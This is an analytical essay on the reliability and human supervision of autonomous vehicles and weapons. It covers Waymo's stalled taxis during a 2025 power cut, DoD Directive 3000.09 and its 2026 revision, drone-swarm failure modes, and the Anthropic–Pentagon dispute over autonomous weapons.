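A single event that disrupts many autonomous systems at once can overwhelm their human supervisors. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street and held up traffic, and the company suspended its service.

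A few days later, Waymo explained that its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 such lights that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm its choice, and the power cut produced so many requests at once that they backed up. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. It said it would adapt them to its current scale and give the cars more information about power cuts.

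So the software could usually handle the unusual situation, and much of the trouble came from the safeguard. In Woods's terms, the requests saturated the remote workers.

The same could happen with weapons. Suppose ten operators supervise 200 drones, and each request for help takes 30 seconds. If each drone asks about once an hour, the operators are busy a sixth of the time. But if smoke covers the battlefield, whether by chance or because an enemy made it, and all 200 drones ask at once, the last one waits ten minutes. By then its target may have moved and its battery may be running out.

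The force could employ more operators, but most of them would usually have nothing to do. It could let the drones act alone when nobody answers, but then supervision would disappear in the most uncertain situations. Or it could make them fly home, but then the enemy could stop an attack with smoke. Whichever it chooses, it should test the supervisors with all the drones sending requests at once.

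### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Just Security points out that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation.

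People can exercise judgment over a weapon's use without approving each shot. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive is less strict than that, since it sets out how officials can approve weapons that choose targets without an operator.

Several provisions deal with conditions the designers didn't expect. Tests must involve an enemy who adapts and include an analysis of unanticipated behaviour. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request input from its operator. Like the monitors described earlier, this rule helps when a weapon would exceed a boundary or time limit, but not when it has mislabelled a vehicle.

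A limit can also become outdated during a mission. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a particular group of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may search for them individually. Tanks driving at 30 kilometres per hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres after 20 minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres, compared with about 20 square kilometres after five minutes. The more ground the drones search, the more likely they are to meet vehicles that the commander never considered.

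Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. Weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massive attacks are exempt from this review if an operator supervises them and they target only objects, not people. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing requirements. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would seem to qualify for the exemption, although Patriot has one of the worst public records of such failures. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, which is when a force is most likely to send weapons into unfamiliar conditions.

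Outsiders can't judge how strict the reviews are. A spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon.

The directive lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, but requires only that the risk of hitting unintended targets be "acceptable" while the weapon still does its job. It adds that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". It gives no number for an acceptable risk, so the senior officials have to choose the balance between mistaken strikes and missed targets in each case.

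Control also conflicts with adaptation. The directive requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside its earlier approval, but it also requires AI software that programmers can change quickly. In Ukraine, countermeasures can appear within two weeks. If officials approve a weapon narrowly, each response to the enemy could need another review, while a broad approval would cover versions of the software that nobody has written yet.

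### The revision and the new command

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

The order calls for AI that is both "optimized" for its intended use and robust. It defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". An official who certifies a weapon as robust under this definition is promising more than tests can show.

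Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that the 90-day deadline might not leave enough time to analyze the dangers to American troops. The letter also warns that an enemy might trigger accidents in hastily fielded weapons, because other countries could respond by closing bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could therefore exploit a weapon's fragility even in peacetime.

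Other people interviewed by NOTUS were less worried about the revision. Republican senator Mike Rounds expected any policy on AI to be outdated within six months. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 version, trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons but wanted Congress to require human judgment by law. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would require it for planning attacks but does not define it. The bill would also make the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress, which would give outsiders some of the data they now lack.

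The CSIS think-tank report *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should also cover software that selects targets and assigns them to many drones. This would help with common-cause failures, because a mistake in the software that commands the whole force can send every type of drone to the wrong place, whereas a mistake in one type's recogniser may affect only that type.

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the Pentagon's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials plan to propose a commander to the president by January 7, 2027, and want the command to begin working by October 1. A new command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act in time. The command's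 official mission is to build cheap uncrewed forces quickly, adapt them and win "the cost exchange". The mission doesn't mention reliability, which may therefore depend on how much weight the commander gives to testing.

### When is a fragile weapon worth fielding?

After the YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026, Colonel Timothy Helfrich of the Air Force defended the programme's choice to accept risk in testing "instead of operational risk". *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, in Breaking Defense, also reports that an exercise with Anduril's competing aircraft continued the same week, so having two suppliers kept one fault from stopping the whole programme.

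This is a good argument for uncrewed aircraft over empty desert, where a failure costs money but no lives. If a flaw crashes one flight in 40 and nobody finds it before a war, a fleet of 100 aircraft that each attempt 40 missions will lose about 64 of them. Losing one aircraft in testing to find the flaw costs far less. But the argument covers only flaws that appear in tests. Helfrich also said the approach lets the Air Force field the aircraft sooner. If the Air Force saves that time by testing less, some of the risk moves back into operations.

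Advocates of cheap drones accept failures in combat too. CSIS reports that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. A lost drone has no crew to rescue, whereas rescuing the two crew members of an F-15E shot down over Iran in April 2026 took 155 aircraft. If a drone costs 1 unit, its target is worth 50, and it fails 60 percent of the time, the average gain is still $0.4\times50-1=19$ units per drone. At that price, an army can afford a very brittle weapon as long as a failure means only a miss.

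If one failure in ten destroys a vehicle on the drone's own side, also worth 50 units, the average gain falls only to 16. Judging such weapons by cost alone is dangerous because it treats the people in that vehicle as expendable, like the drone. Expendable drones therefore make most sense at sea or on a front without civilians, with a short flight time and only one warhead each. They make much less sense in a city, or where an army depends on all of them working on the same day.

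CSIS adds that waiting is also risky, because Russia learns from every autonomous attack. Its evidence is not entirely consistent, since it says both that nobody has fielded a completely autonomous drone and that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems. Its recommendation is more cautious than its warning. It wants American forces to gain experience in their own exercises, where they control the conditions and can stop a failing system.

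In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased, and Heller expects machines to eventually follow the laws of war better than humans do.

A fair comparison needs real soldiers and more than average error rates. Suppose 100 soldiers each have an independent 4 percent chance of firing at the wrong target, while 100 drones have a 2 percent chance of all doing so together. The drones make half as many mistakes on average, but only they have a realistic chance of making 100 at once. Heller's argument is most persuasive when a person would have only seconds to decide and could do little better than guess, as in a mass missile attack. It is weaker when a person has time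 to check the machine's choice, because the machine should then be compared with a soldier and machine together rather than a soldier alone.

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, said that current frontier models, including its own, were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and it refused to remove contract terms against that use. It supported partly autonomous weapons and did not permanently rule out fully autonomous ones. The Pentagon's response was mostly about who should decide. As the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* explains, the department wanted vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and it took "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic. Trump's June order goes further and forbids arrangements that let a company disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on.

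Both sides have a point about resilience. A supplier that can switch off a model could make every unit using it fail at once. But removing the supplier's veto doesn't make the model more reliable, and a lawful system can still fail in unfamiliar conditions. Anthropic was judging the models of early 2026, so its judgment needs to be checked again for newer ones. That judgment matters most for weapons that would choose targets among civilians without a link to an operator. The same error rate might be acceptable in a model that summarises reports for an analyst who has time to check them.

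Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, proposes that AI systems should have to pass certification before the Pentagon awards contracts for them. This would put the burden of proof on the seller before the Pentagon has committed to buying. The proposal suits finished commercial software better than new weapons, because the Pentagon usually has to sign a contract before there is a weapon to test. Certification would also be more useful for a missile battery near a busy airport than for a cheap scout drone, which could be obsolete by the time it was certified.

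A certificate based on a recogniser's test score would also soon be out of date if the recogniser were updated frequently. Certified limits on area, flight time and number of shots would stay valid for longer, and they would restrict the harm from mistakes that no tester had foreseen.
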